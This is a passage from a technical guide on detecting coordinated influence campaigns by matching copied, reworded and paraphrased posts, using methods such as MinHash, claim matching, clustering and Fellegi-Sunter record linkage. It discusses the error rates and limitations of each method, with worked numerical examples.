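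The false positive rate of 3.75% doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag human journalists, because the negative cases included no independent human reports of the same events. Journalists also reuse each other's work in their own words. *Rewrite the News* (2026) found reused material in 52% of 1,037 articles from the news agency STA, most of it paraphrased or combined from several sources. The BBC experiment also didn't test paraphrases that someone had edited afterwards, or angry comments in slang generated at an operator's request.

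The method also requires someone to have already found the original. That may be acceptable for a monitor who has a known campaign post. The monitor could ask several language models for many rewordings of the post and search the platform for near-copies of each. This might find posts that share no wording with the known post, but it would also multiply accidental matches. The monitor might also miss reworded posts because the operator had used a different prompt, so finding nothing would not show that there were none.

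### Copy-paste campaigns on social networks

Many operators still don't reword their posts. Ichikawa and colleagues counted a wording as coordinated if at least four accounts had posted it and at least one account had posted it four times or more. These wordings made up 96% of the 516 million posts by the Chinese-language accounts in their data. An account counted as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts, and 734,173 accounts met this threshold. Most of these accounts' posts were not political.

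X has since suspended 96.8% of those accounts, compared with 22% in a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. This supports the method, although X doesn't publish its reasons and may itself look for copied text. The study can't show how common copying is among all campaigns, because its definition of coordination requires copying. *Israel-Hamas War on X* has a similar limitation. It found 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts, which relied mainly on retweeting and copy-pasting, but it detected coordination by looking for shared material.

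*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) used MinHash on three-character sequences and flagged 80,960 of 174,458 AI agents for duplicated posts.

A campaign may also mix copying with rewording and translation. In *Unmasking information manipulation*, Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023) at the French agency VIGINUM examined posts from 2021 by accounts that Twitter had removed for promoting Venezuelan government messages. They used embeddings to find posts with the same meaning and then compared their spelling. For each pair, they counted the letters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one post into the other, and divided by the length of the longer post. Pairs that scored below 0.31 counted as copies. They found 9,381 copied pairs, 1,047 reworded pairs and 7,887 translated pairs, so a search for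 copies alone would have missed almost half of the pairs.

Counting changed letters works better on short posts than counting word sequences. The light edit of the Harwick sentence adds five letters, bringing the text to 68, so its distance is 0.07 and it easily counts as a copy. The denial, at 0.05, also counts as one. But the program has to compare the posts pair by pair. Richard and colleagues needed 2 minutes and 40 seconds for 1,000 messages on a single processor core. At that rate, a million messages would take about five years. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, solved this by using MinHash to find candidates and measuring the edits only for those. The French method is available in VIGINUM's *D3lta*, a free software library.

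### When to use word overlap

Word overlap is a good first pass because it removes the obvious copies before slower methods are used on the rest. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes using MinHash on a collection of factual claims to remove near-copies with a similarity of at least 0.7, then comparing embeddings to find paraphrases that MinHash had missed. Word overlap is also easier to check than an embedding score, since anyone can read the two posts side by side.

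Word overlap can also find quoted fragments, although ordinary MinHash is unsuitable for this. If a 1,000-word article quotes a 50-word post in full, the two share 48 three-word sequences out of 998, a similarity of only 0.05. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that instead looks for matching hashes in the same order and with roughly the same spacing in both texts. The program hashes each word sequence, slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest in each window. With five-word sequences and windows of four hashes, any shared run of eight words is certain to leave a common hash.

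On 2,000 test cases from each of three collections, this method separated copied passages from other text almost perfectly, while MinHash did badly. The text it had to reject included paraphrases by a language model. It is therefore good at finding quotations partly because it ignores rewording, so a monitor shouldn't expect it to find reworded text too.

No threshold suits every kind of text. Arakelyan and colleagues aimed for about 0.72 because they judged that the usual 0.8 would miss most reprinted news. A monitor should label some pairs from the platform in question, use them to choose the sequence length and threshold, and measure the errors on another set. Silcock and colleagues did this by tuning their methods on the 1955 newspapers and testing them on those from 1930 and 1974. A monitor should also check how much the result changes with the threshold. In Ichikawa and colleagues'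 study, the share of accounts above the cutoff for coordinated accounts changed little, from 72.1% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 68.9% at 0.5 and 66.8% at 0.7. If a similar change doubles a monitor's count, the count reflects the threshold more than the campaign.

Clusters that grow too large are a sign of false matches. Silcock and colleagues ran hashing with 15 bands of 2 on 10 million newspaper articles and accepted every candidate as a duplicate. This setting accepts 76% of pairs with a similarity of 0.3, but also 14% of pairs with a similarity of 0.1. The average reproduced article appeared 11.55 times in the hashing results, compared with about 6.3 times in the hand-labelled data and 6.41 times in the trained embedding model's results. Many programs also chain matches, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster. A few false matches can then merge large groups of unrelated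 posts.

Large clusters may also consist of texts made from the same template. Lee and colleagues found flight advertisements identical except for the places, dates and number of flights. A monitor can catch both problems by reading a random sample from the largest clusters.

Missed rewordings are harder to notice because the search returns nothing to inspect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis count copied content among the surface signals that language models make easy to avoid. One warning sign is a sudden drop in matches while the suspect accounts keep posting as much as before, as happened at DC Weekly. Another is a group of posts that share links or images but no longer share any wording. The monitor can also test the search by adding fifty AI rewordings of a known post to the data and counting how many the search finds. If it finds none, an empty result from the platform is no evidence that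 the campaign has stopped.

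## Matching posts by the claim they make

A monitor has to compare the claims in posts to find full paraphrases, which word overlap misses. Fact-checkers have worked on this problem for years because they don't want to check the same rumour twice. Their software searches existing fact-checks for one that applies to a new post. A monitor can use the same software to look for posts that repeat a campaign's claim.

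Fact-checkers still match two posts if one fact-check would settle both, and *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (Cheng, Quelle and Hale, 2026) defines a claim in much the same way. This rule has a drawback for monitors, who shouldn't match a claim with its denial. Some researchers do match them, because the same fact-check settles both.

### The steps of claim matching

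The software first extracts the claim from the post, which may only imply it. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German post about an "occupier statute" that would supposedly lapse if fewer than half of voters turned out. The matching fact-check addresses the claim "Germany is an occupied country", a sentence that appears nowhere in the post. A language model can often write out such an implied claim. If a post makes two claims, the model should write two sentences. The matching procedure in *FactReview* also splits compound statements before matching them.

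Cruder methods can miss the claim. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that searches a database of debunked claims using only the first 100 characters of a text, in place of its title. This search would miss a claim in the second paragraph, but the tool also runs another search on more of the text.

The software then computes an embedding of each claim and retrieves its nearest neighbours. The pipeline in *MMMMM* (2026) embeds a paraphrase of each post's message, where one is available, to reduce the influence of wording. Cheng and colleagues' program fetched ten neighbours for each post and kept doubling that number until the least similar one fell below the similarity threshold. A fixed limit of ten would have missed most of the matches for a very common claim.

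An embedding model processes each text separately, so it can miss differences that matter only when two texts are compared. A reranker is a slower model that reads the post together with each candidate and reorders the candidates. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) shows why this helps. A Spanish post and an unrelated English claim both mentioned abortion and nine months, but one was about a proposal in California and the other about one in Ohio. In tests on 47 languages, reranking with a large language model gave the best results.

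Reranking every pair would take too much computation. With a million posts, comparing each one to only its 50 nearest candidates reduces the reranker's comparisons from 500 billion to 50 million. A person or a language model then decides which candidates match, and the software groups the matches into clusters.

### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers often score the retrieval step with Mean Average Precision at k, or MAP@k, which rewards a system for placing correct matches near the top of its first k results. For a single post with R correct matches, the average precision is

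AP@k = (1/R) × the sum of the precision at every rank, up to k, that holds a correct match

MAP@k is the mean of this over all posts. Suppose a system returns five candidates for each of three posts:

- The first post has two correct matches, at ranks 1 and 4. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75.
- The second post has one correct match, at rank 2, which gives 0.5.
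- The third post has one correct match, but the system didn't return it, which gives 0.

MAP@5 is therefore (0.75 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.42. Success@5 is the share of posts with at least one correct match among the five candidates, which is 2/3 here.

A monitor cannot tell from either score how many false matches to expect. The system always returns five candidates, even for a post that matches nothing, and the tests described below use only posts with a known match.

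### How edits affect retrieval

People change claims as they pass them on. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) measured how much six kinds of edit interfere with retrieval. They changed the capitalization of claims, added typos and slang, negated them, swapped names, had a language model rewrite them, and put them into four varieties of English: African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois. Every kind of edit except dialect had a mild and a strong version. GPT-4o made all the edits except the capitalization changes, then checked whether the original fact-check still applied to the result.

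The researchers used English tweets from two datasets. The task is to match 202 test tweets with short summaries of checked claims in CheckThat22, and 537 test tweets with full fact-checking articles in FactCheckTweet. The researchers tried twelve retrieval models, including BM25, a standard search method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. The table gives two drops in MAP@20, in percentage points: the largest for any of the twelve models, and the largest for NV-Embed-v2, an embedding model built from a large language model.

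| Edit | Largest drop, CheckThat22 | Largest drop, FactCheckTweet | NV-Embed-v2, CheckThat22 | NV-Embed-v2, FactCheckTweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 35.4 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Typos and slang | 15.8 | 17.6 | none | 3.0 |
| Negation | 27.2 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Swapped names | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 13.0 |
| Rewrite by a language model | 1.7 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Dialect | 11.4 | 15.3 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

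Rewriting by a language model is the edit that matters most for tracking model output, and it reduced performance the least. On CheckThat22 it improved several models' results, probably because the rewrites were tidier than the original tweets. But on FactCheckTweet it lowered the score of all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used model, by up to 9.2 points, so the result doesn't hold for every model and dataset.

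This is encouraging for monitors, but the test was fairly easy. BM25 relies entirely on shared words, yet it lost less than one point to the rewrites on CheckThat22, so the rewrites must have kept many of the distinctive words, such as names. An operator could ask for rewrites that avoid those words. In a human review of 60 claims with typos, swapped names or dialect, every edit GPT-4o had accepted was valid, but it had accepted only about 56% of the valid edits. If it tended to reject the more drastic changes, the remaining edits would be easier to match than real ones.

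The large drop for capital letters occurs because some models treat "Apple" and "apple" as different words, which makes a tweet entirely in capitals unusual input. Converting everything to lower case should remove most of the problem.

For monitors, a lower score on negated claims can be a good sign. Magomere and colleagues counted a negated claim as a match, so a model lost points if it moved a denial away from the claim it denied. Sentence-T5-large lost 27.2 points, and its training may have taught it to push contradictory sentences apart, which is what a monitor wants. NV-Embed-v2's score changed little because it ranked the fact-check almost as highly for the denial as for the claim. Some swapped names cause the same problem. The researchers allowed "a Harvard study" to become "an Oxford study", but in a count of posts about Harwick library, a post about Selwick library should probably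 not be a match.

### What reranking and retraining can repair

Magomere and colleagues then had a strong reranker reorder the 50 nearest candidates. This helped the weaker models a lot, but couldn't recover fact-checks missing from those 50. On CheckThat22, the model that handled capitals worst still lost 25.5 points. On FactCheckTweet, swapping all the names in a claim still lowered ten of the twelve models' scores by 10 to 19 points. Reranking also made some good results worse, lowering NV-Embed-v2's score on negated CheckThat22 claims by 8.2 points.

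The researchers also tried three ways to improve retrieval with all-mpnet-base-v2, which is much smaller than NV-Embed-v2 and takes less compute to run. They trained it on matching tweets and fact-checks, trained it to give edited versions of a claim nearly the same embedding, and had GPT-4o rewrite each tweet in a standard form before the search. With all three, its MAP@20 on CheckThat22 rose from 0.66 to 0.89 for swapped names and from 0.65 to 0.87 for Nigerian Pidgin. On 721 longer claims from other sources, the best combination raised its MAP@20 from 0.53 to 0.62. NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.64 on those claims without any of these changes.

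A monitor shouldn't copy these remedies unchanged. The edited versions used in training included negations, so the model learns to treat a claim and its denial as similar. Leaving out the negated pairs would avoid this. Another risk is that a language model used to standardise the posts may refuse some of them. GPT-4o refused only two claims, which had sensitive political or religious content, but refusals could be more common in a campaign about such subjects, so a monitor should count them.

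### Matching across languages

SemEval-2025 Task 7 was a competition to find the right fact-check for a social media post. It drew on 28,092 posts in 27 languages and 205,751 claims checked by 142 organisations, and the organisers added newer posts and claims for the final test. A system succeeded on a post if a correct claim was among its top ten results.

The best team succeeded on 96.0% of posts when the post and the claim were in the same language, and the best cross-language score was 85.9%. BM25, run on English translations, scored 81.2% and 60.3% respectively. Most teams did worse on Polish and Turkish, which weren't in the training data, than on the other languages.

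Both winning scores look slightly too high. The 96.0% is an average over ten languages, including Malay, where the winner found every match but had only 686 claims to search. In English, with 145,287 claims, it succeeded on 91.6% of posts. In the cross-language part, 1,923 of the 5,322 test pairs (36%) matched a post with a claim in the same language. The organisers included these so that teams couldn't simply rule out claims in the post's own language. If the winner found 96% of these same-language pairs, its success rate on the rest was only about 80%. A further limitation is that 44% of all the pairs matched a Hindi post with an English claim, so some other language combinations were hardly tested.

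Some apparent errors may be correct matches that nobody had labelled. When Peng and colleagues inspected results for 87 posts from the original collection, they found many unlabelled links, especially between languages. About 15% of the labelled links in that collection depended on a picture or video, so a system that reads only text could not reliably find them.

### Deciding which candidates match

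A fact-checker can use a list of ten candidates that includes one correct match, because picking it out takes about a minute. Monitoring a million posts would produce too many lists to check by hand, so the software has to reject the nine wrong candidates itself.

In *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System*, Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025) took 100 posts in each of ten languages, retrieved 50 fact-checks for each post and asked language models to keep only the relevant ones. Mistral Large gave the best balance, removing 90% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also losing 15% of the relevant ones. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, removed 93% of the irrelevant fact-checks but lost 44% of the relevant ones.

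If one of the 50 candidates is correct and Mistral Large removes 90% of the incorrect ones, it would still accept about five of those 49, so about five of every six accepted matches would be wrong. The true share is probably lower, because the labels came from the same collection, which has missing links. Even so, a monitor can't treat the number of accepted matches as a count of true matches without checking a sample by hand.

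These models date from around 2024, and newer ones should do better. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports results on matching claims about science in English, French and German to the papers behind them. The score is 1 if the correct paper is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to fifth. Reranking with Qwen3-8B raised the average from 0.64 to 0.74. The high precision in *FactReview*'s audit suggests that the yes-or-no decision can be quite reliable when the claims are tidy and the rules are strict, though social media posts are usually messier than scientific claims.

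### Clusters and chaining

The simplest way to turn matches into clusters is to link every pair of posts above a similarity threshold and follow the links. As with near-copies, this chaining can merge unrelated posts. Take four invented posts:

- A: "Harwick library will open on Sundays."
- B: "Harwick library will open on Sundays and council tax will rise."
- C: "Council tax will rise in Harwick and the swimming pool will close."
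- D: "Harwick swimming pool will close."

Suppose the embeddings of neighbouring posts, pictured as arrows, are 25 degrees apart, so that A and D are 75 degrees apart. The cosine similarities are then as follows.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| B | | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| C | | | 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.88, A links to B, B to C, and C to D, so all four posts end up in one cluster even though A and D share only the town. Extracting one claim at a time would break this chain. Requiring every pair in a cluster to pass the threshold would also keep A and D apart, but it could separate posts that make the same claim in different words.

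Cheng and colleagues linked posts in this way, with a threshold of 0.88, in a set of 446,829 posts about Covid conspiracy theories from January 2020 to November 2022. Within their clusters, posts with no direct link became less similar as the time between them grew. The researchers interpret this as claims mutating, and found that claims whose wording drifted in the first 24 hours survived 27% longer. Some of the drift may be due to chaining. One cluster contained a post accusing the national media of pretending that child sex trafficking doesn't exist and another accusing the Democratic Party of using child trafficking as a cover, and these would probably need separate fact-checks.

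The threshold also has to be chosen for each model, because a value chosen for one can't be reused for another. Cheng and colleagues chose 0.88 for all-mpnet-base-v2 after reading the least similar posts in their clusters, while a study of news articles, described below, used 0.50 for a different model.

To compare clustering methods, researchers need a large collection of claims with known clusters. Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga (2025) built three such collections in *MultiClaimNet*. The largest has 85,300 fact-checked claims in 78 languages, grouped into 30,900 clusters. They paired each claim with its nearest neighbour, used three language models to check whether the two were the same claim, and linked the pair if all three models classified it as a match. They then looked for missing links between the resulting clusters in a similar way.

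Methods that worked on a small collection could fail completely on a large one. HDBSCAN, a popular method that looks for dense groups of points, scored 79.4 on the Adjusted Rand Index for 1,187 claims but 0.7 for 85,300 claims. Agglomerative clustering, which starts with every claim on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups, was the only method to do reasonably well on the large collection, scoring 57.4. HDBSCAN's failure would be easy to miss on V-measure, another common score, where it still reached 0.84 out of 1 because V-measure does not correct for chance agreement.

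The software sometimes split one claim into two, which makes a rumour look like several smaller ones. It separated "Tedros Adhanom was arrested by Interpol" from "WHO Chief Arrested For Crimes Against Humanity", apparently because it didn't connect the name with the job. It also sometimes merged different claims, which makes a rumour look bigger than it is. For example, it combined a claim that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had threatened to send missiles to Spain with a claim that he wanted Brazil's military to overthrow Jair Bolsonaro.

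The reference clusters are imperfect too. Panchendrarajan and colleagues built them by following links from claim to claim, so a cluster can include claims that are connected only through other claims. The largest cluster consists of claims about Russian attacks on Ukraine that may refer to different attacks.

Training an embedding model on claims seems to make it better at clustering them. *Claim2Vec* (2026) presents a model trained on pairs of matching claims in many languages. The model beat 14 other multilingual models at clustering on three datasets and corrected most of the splits made by the model it started from. The gains were especially large for clusters that mixed languages, which makes it promising for tracking campaigns that translate their posts.

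### Following stories across news sites

The same approach can follow a story from one website to another. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, collected 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites between January 2022 and July 2023. They cut the articles into 428 million passages of up to 100 words, embedded them and grouped them into 146,212 clusters, each treated as one story. Clustering took the equivalent of 12 days on one powerful graphics processor. In a check of 30 clusters, 99.3% of the passages belonged in their cluster, but the check did not measure how many matching passages the clustering missed.

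A story here means coverage of the same event or issue, which is broader than a claim. Hanley and colleagues therefore added stance detection, which classifies a passage as for, against or neutral towards a subject such as vaccines. This separates an anti-vaccine article from one that defends vaccination. It helps less with denials of a particular claim, because a press officer may favour Sunday opening and still deny that the library is planning it.

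The researchers also used the order of publication to infer which sites tend to take stories from which others. Reliable and mixed-reliability sites had the most influence on which stories other sites covered. The method also identified a network of right-leaning sites, all owned by the company Metric Media, that presented themselves as local news. But the inference assumes that each site got a story from exactly one other site in the collection, so if two sites rewrite the same press release, the slower one may appear to have copied the faster one.

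The researchers discarded any cluster in which at least half the passages came from a single site, to remove repeated headers and author biographies. This filter could also remove a campaign that published mainly on one site, which would be a problem for some monitors. *Tracking and Identifying International Propaganda and Influence Networks Online* (Hanley, 2025) extends the approach to more than 40,000 sites in many languages.

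### Claims that nobody has checked

A database of fact-checks omits the many false claims that no one has checked. When a check does appear, it may come late. In Panchendrarajan and colleagues' largest collection, half of the repeats appeared within 1.6 days of a claim's first appearance, and three-quarters within 29.3 days.

Cheng and colleagues found the posts for their study by searching for keywords from 562 fact-checks gathered between February and June 2020, but the posts run to November 2022. A conspiracy theory that emerged in 2021 would be in their data only if posts about it contained keywords from those earlier fact-checks.

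A monitor can avoid the database by comparing posts with each other, or with known posts from a campaign. Chausson and Ross's claim extraction also works without a database, and they checked its recall and precision against samples they had annotated by hand. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) uses a language model to sum up each cluster of claims in one to three "super-claims", broader assertions of 10 to 20 words. These are useful for finding out what a campaign is arguing but less suitable for counting, because one super-claim can cover many separate claims that no single fact-check would settle.

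The number of such groups may also be an artifact of the method. The pipeline in *MMMMM* sets the number of clusters so that each has about 50 posts. A subject with 5,000 posts will yield about 100 clusters, however many stories people are spreading about it.

### When people make the same claim independently

The main objection to claim matching is that unconnected people often make the same claim. If the Harwick council announces Sunday opening, hundreds of residents may post the news in their own words, and the software will correctly match all their posts with the operator's. A match therefore doesn't show that two posts have a common source or that a language model wrote either of them.

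This is worse for political opinions than for odd rumours, because many people sincerely express the same views a campaign is promoting. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to pick out manipulative posts and then clusters them by intent. The paper acknowledges that the line between a coordinated narrative and someone's own radical views is blurry. Its partial answer is that clustering will discard wrongly flagged posts, because they won't form the large groups typical of a campaign. That may work for unusual opinions, but a popular one will form a large group even without a campaign.

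Given this objection, a monitor cannot use the number of matches to measure a campaign's size. The monitor needs other clues, such as shared links or timing, to connect the posts with an operator, and even then like-minded channels can cause false alarms.

Claim matching measures how widely a claim is circulating, whoever is posting it. A monitor can count the claim's posts and views on each platform, see when it spreads to another language and check whether it fades after a correction. For some harms, this matters more than whether AI wrote the posts. A false cancer cure is as dangerous when a sincere believer posts it as when a chatbot wrote it. The count also puts an upper limit on the size of a campaign. If a monitor finds 300 posts making a claim and estimates that the search missed another 100, the campaign can't have published more than about 400 posts making that claim on the platforms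 searched, however it worded them.

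## Linking posts to a common source by combining weak clues

Posts that make the same claim can come from different sources, so a monitor also needs clues such as when the posts appeared and what they link to. Each clue is weak, because unrelated posts often appear in the same hour or link to the same site. Statisticians developed record linkage for the similar problem of working out whether a hospital record and a death certificate belong to the same person when neither has an identity number.

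No published study seems to have applied the standard record linkage model to paraphrased posts, so its use here is a proposal. Related work covers parts of the problem. *Are 140 Characters Enough?* (2014) links anonymous sets of tweets to their authors with naive Bayes, which combines clues in much the same way as the record linkage model. *Characterization of Cross-posting Activity for Professional Users across Facebook, Twitter and Google+* (2017) found 176,000 cross-posts by 616 users with a simple rule requiring two similarity scores of at least 0.5, but it started with accounts already matched to each user. *Text Similarity Analysis* (2024), a document released by the US government, describes software that draws a network of authors using only one clue, the similarity of their published texts.

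### The Fellegi-Sunter model

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, published the standard model in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). It compares two records item by item and lists the results in a comparison vector, such as "surname agrees, birth year agrees, street differs". Each result has two probabilities:

m = P(result | the records have the same source)

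u = P(result | the records have different sources)

Two records of the same person nearly always give the same birth year, so m is close to 1. Two different people might share a birth year once in 70 pairs, so u is about 0.014. Agreement on birth year is therefore about 70 times as likely for the same person as for two different people. The weight of a result is the logarithm of this ratio:

weight = log(m/u)

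The weight is positive if the result is more common among records of the same person and negative if it is less common. If the clues are independent, the program can add their weights. An item missing from either record gets a weight of zero.

Agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. Fellegi, in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, gives the ratio for a shared surname as roughly 1/p, where p is the share of people who have it. The ratio is 100 for a surname that one person in 100 has, and 10,000 for a surname that one in 10,000 has. For the same reason, two posts that link to an obscure website are better evidence of a common source than two that link to YouTube.

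The program then compares the total weight with two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and leaves the rest for a person to review. The user sets the thresholds by deciding what share of unrelated pairs the program may link and what share of true pairs it may reject. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, if m and u are correct, ranking by m/u leaves the fewest pairs to review for any choice of these two error rates.

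*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) notes that the model is easier to interpret as a probability of a match. To get one, the program multiplies the prior odds, which are the odds before looking at any clue, by the ratio for each clue:

odds of a common source = prior odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

### From people to posts

For posts, the clues could be the signals that researchers already use to detect coordinated accounts. The table lists five, with reasons why unrelated posts might match on each one.

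| Clue | Possible definition of agreement | Innocent reason for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | Embedding similarity above a threshold | Both authors are reacting to the same news |
| Time gap | Posted within six hours of each other | Most people in a country post in the evening |
| Rare link domain | Both link to the same little-known site | A local newspaper broke the story |
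| Reused image | Same picture, even if someone cropped it | The picture is a popular meme |
| Account age | Accounts created in the same week | Many people joined the platform at once |

Posts from a common source aren't necessarily part of a campaign. *It Doesn't Break Just on Twitter* (2014) examined 382 links that appeared on Facebook and Twitter at the same time. For 271 of them, the same posting tool, such as HootSuite, had published the link on both networks, probably for one person or business with an account on each. *Report task 5.2 Detection methods* gives the example of a national news agency whose local accounts share the same links. Even if the model links all these posts correctly, someone still has to find out who the source is.

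To see how the clues combine, suppose one pair of posts has a common source for every 10,000 pairs that don't. All values in this example are invented.

| Clue | m | u | Ratio if the posts agree | Ratio if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High similarity of meaning | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 | 0.20 |
| Posted within six hours | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Same rare domain | 0.3 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.70 |

When two posts disagree on a clue, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u). If two posts are highly similar and appeared within six hours of each other, the odds that they share a source are 1/10,000 × 400 × 7, or 0.28, a probability of 22%. If they also link to the same rare domain, the odds rise to 84 and the probability to 99%. If the monitor checks the links and finds no shared domain, the odds fall to 0.196 and the probability to 16%. The drop is small because 70% of pairs with a common source don't share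 a rare domain either.

The next table applies these values to a million pairs, of which about 100 have a common source.

| Similar? | Within six hours? | Same domain? | Probability of a common source | Pairs with a common source | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 99% | 17 | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 80% | 7 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 16% | 39 | 200 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4% | 4 | 100 |
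| Yes | No | No | 0.9% | 17 | 1,800 |
| All other combinations | | | 0.2% or less | 16 | 998,000 |

With thresholds of 85% and 10%, the program would link 17 pairs by itself, almost all of them correctly. A person would review the 248 pairs in the next two rows, perhaps by reading the accounts' profiles and older posts. If the reviewer made no mistakes, the monitor would find 63 of the 100 true pairs. With the second threshold lowered to 0.5%, the reviewer could find another 21, but would have to read about 1,900 more pairs.

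### Comparing only some of the pairs

Two files of 100,000 records each make 10 billion pairs. To avoid comparing them all, Fellegi and Sunter suggested dividing the files into blocks, for instance by the sound of the surname, then comparing records only within a block and treating all other pairs as unrelated. Blocking therefore produces fewer false links but misses more true ones.

Fellegi's tutorial says the ideal blocking variable rarely contains errors and splits the files into many small blocks. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, warn that large blocks save little work, but very small ones can lose many true links. One remedy is to run several passes with a different variable each time.

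One pass could compare each post with its 50 nearest neighbours in meaning, another could compare posts that link to the same rare domain, and a third could compare posts with the same image. The second and third passes matter because the first would miss the connection between posts when one operator pushes two unrelated claims.

A monitor must not count a blocking variable again as a clue. Suppose the program compares only highly similar pairs. In the example, these pairs have odds of 1 to 25 of a common source (1/10,000 × 400), or 4%. Every pair in the block is highly similar, so similarity can't distinguish the pairs with a common source from the rest. A monitor who multiplied by 400 again would wrongly get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

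### Estimating m and u without labels

The example took m and u as known, but in practice a monitor has to estimate them. A random sample of pairs is usually enough to estimate u, since nearly all of them will be unrelated. Estimating m is harder because it requires pairs with a common source, which are the ones the monitor is looking for.

Fellegi and Sunter gave two solutions. The first uses outside knowledge, such as how common each surname is and how often clerks misspell names. The second needs at least three independent clues. With three, the program counts how often each combination agrees and solves seven equations for seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u and the number of true matches.

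According to *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019), the usual method today is expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. It starts from a guess at m, u and the share of pairs that match. In the first step, it uses these values to calculate the probability gᵢ that each pair i is a match. In the second, it treats a pair with a probability of 22% as 0.22 of a match and 0.78 of a non-match, and recalculates the values for each clue:

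m = sum of gᵢ over pairs that agree / sum of gᵢ over all pairs

u = sum of (1 − gᵢ) over pairs that agree / sum of (1 − gᵢ) over all pairs

The new share of matches is the average of gᵢ. The program repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Two free programs do this, fastLink in the statistical language R and Splink in Python. Enamorado, Fifield and Imai designed fastLink for large files such as voter rolls and describe it in *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records*.

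The method finds the two groups of pairs that best explain the pattern of agreement, but these groups may not be "same source" and "different sources". They could easily be "about the same news story" and "about different stories", because posts about one story are alike in meaning, timing and links. This mix-up is more likely when true matches are rare, since a few hundred campaign pairs have little effect on the estimates. The best safeguard is probably to estimate m from a campaign with known members and keep it fixed. Provider reports such as OpenAI's could supply some of these campaigns, though they tend to feature operators careless enough to get caught.

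### When clues overlap

The formula assumes that clues are independent both among unrelated posts and among posts with a common source. In each group, agreement on one clue must not make agreement on another more likely.

The simplest violation is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the monitor adds a similarity score from a second embedding model and gives it the same m and u as the first. If the two models always agree, the second score adds no information. But the program multiplies the odds by 400 again, raising the probability from similarity and timing from 22% to 99%.

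Breaking news can make timing a weaker clue. In the example, 10% of unrelated pairs appeared within six hours of each other. Among highly similar unrelated pairs, the share is perhaps half, because such posts are often reactions to the same event. The ratio for timing is then 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, instead of 7, and the probability of a common source based on the first two clues falls from 22% to 5%.

The third clue can fail in the same way. If a small local newspaper broke the story, its domain is rare in the collection as a whole but common in posts about that story. Suppose that in 5% of the unrelated pairs that are similar and close in time, both posts link to it. The ratio for the domain then falls from 300 to 6, and the probability from all three clues is 25%, compared with 99% in the original calculation.

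Fellegi's own remedy is to merge overlapping clues. Two people who share a first name usually share a sex as well, so he suggests treating first name and sex as a single item. In *FlexRL*, a paper about their R package of that name, Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) likewise merged working status and branch of activity into "occupation" when they linked two waves of an Italian household survey. A monitor could merge similarity and timing into one clue with four possible results and measure how often each occurs among unrelated posts. It should measure this during busy news events as well as on quiet days.

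Kamat and Gutman also describe versions of the model that estimate the dependence between clues, but these versions have more values to estimate, which is hard when there are few true matches. Comparing posts only with others about the same event is simpler, as long as the monitor recalculates u within each event.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would still work well with dependent items if the files contained enough identifying information, although the weights would lose their meaning as probabilities. That is reasonable for census records with names, addresses and dates of birth, but posts contain much less identifying information, so a monitor has more reason to worry about dependence.

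### One source, many posts

Much linkage software is designed for files in which each person appears at most once. FlexRL, for example, links each record to at most one record in the other file. But an operator may publish 200 posts, and all 19,900 possible pairs of those posts have a common source.

Deciding on each pair separately can give contradictory results: the program might link post A to B and B to C, but not A to C. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) lists treating pairs separately as one of the model's weaknesses. Newer models avoid this by assigning every record to an unobserved source, which can have any number of records. They need more computing power, and nobody seems to have tried them on posts.

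The monitor can also compare accounts. Two accounts that post similar messages within six hours of each other on twenty different days are more suspicious than two that do so once. The monitor can't multiply the ratio twenty times, though, because two supporters of the same football club will also post similar messages at the same time after every match. It would be safer to treat the number of coincidences as one clue and measure u among unrelated accounts interested in the same subject.

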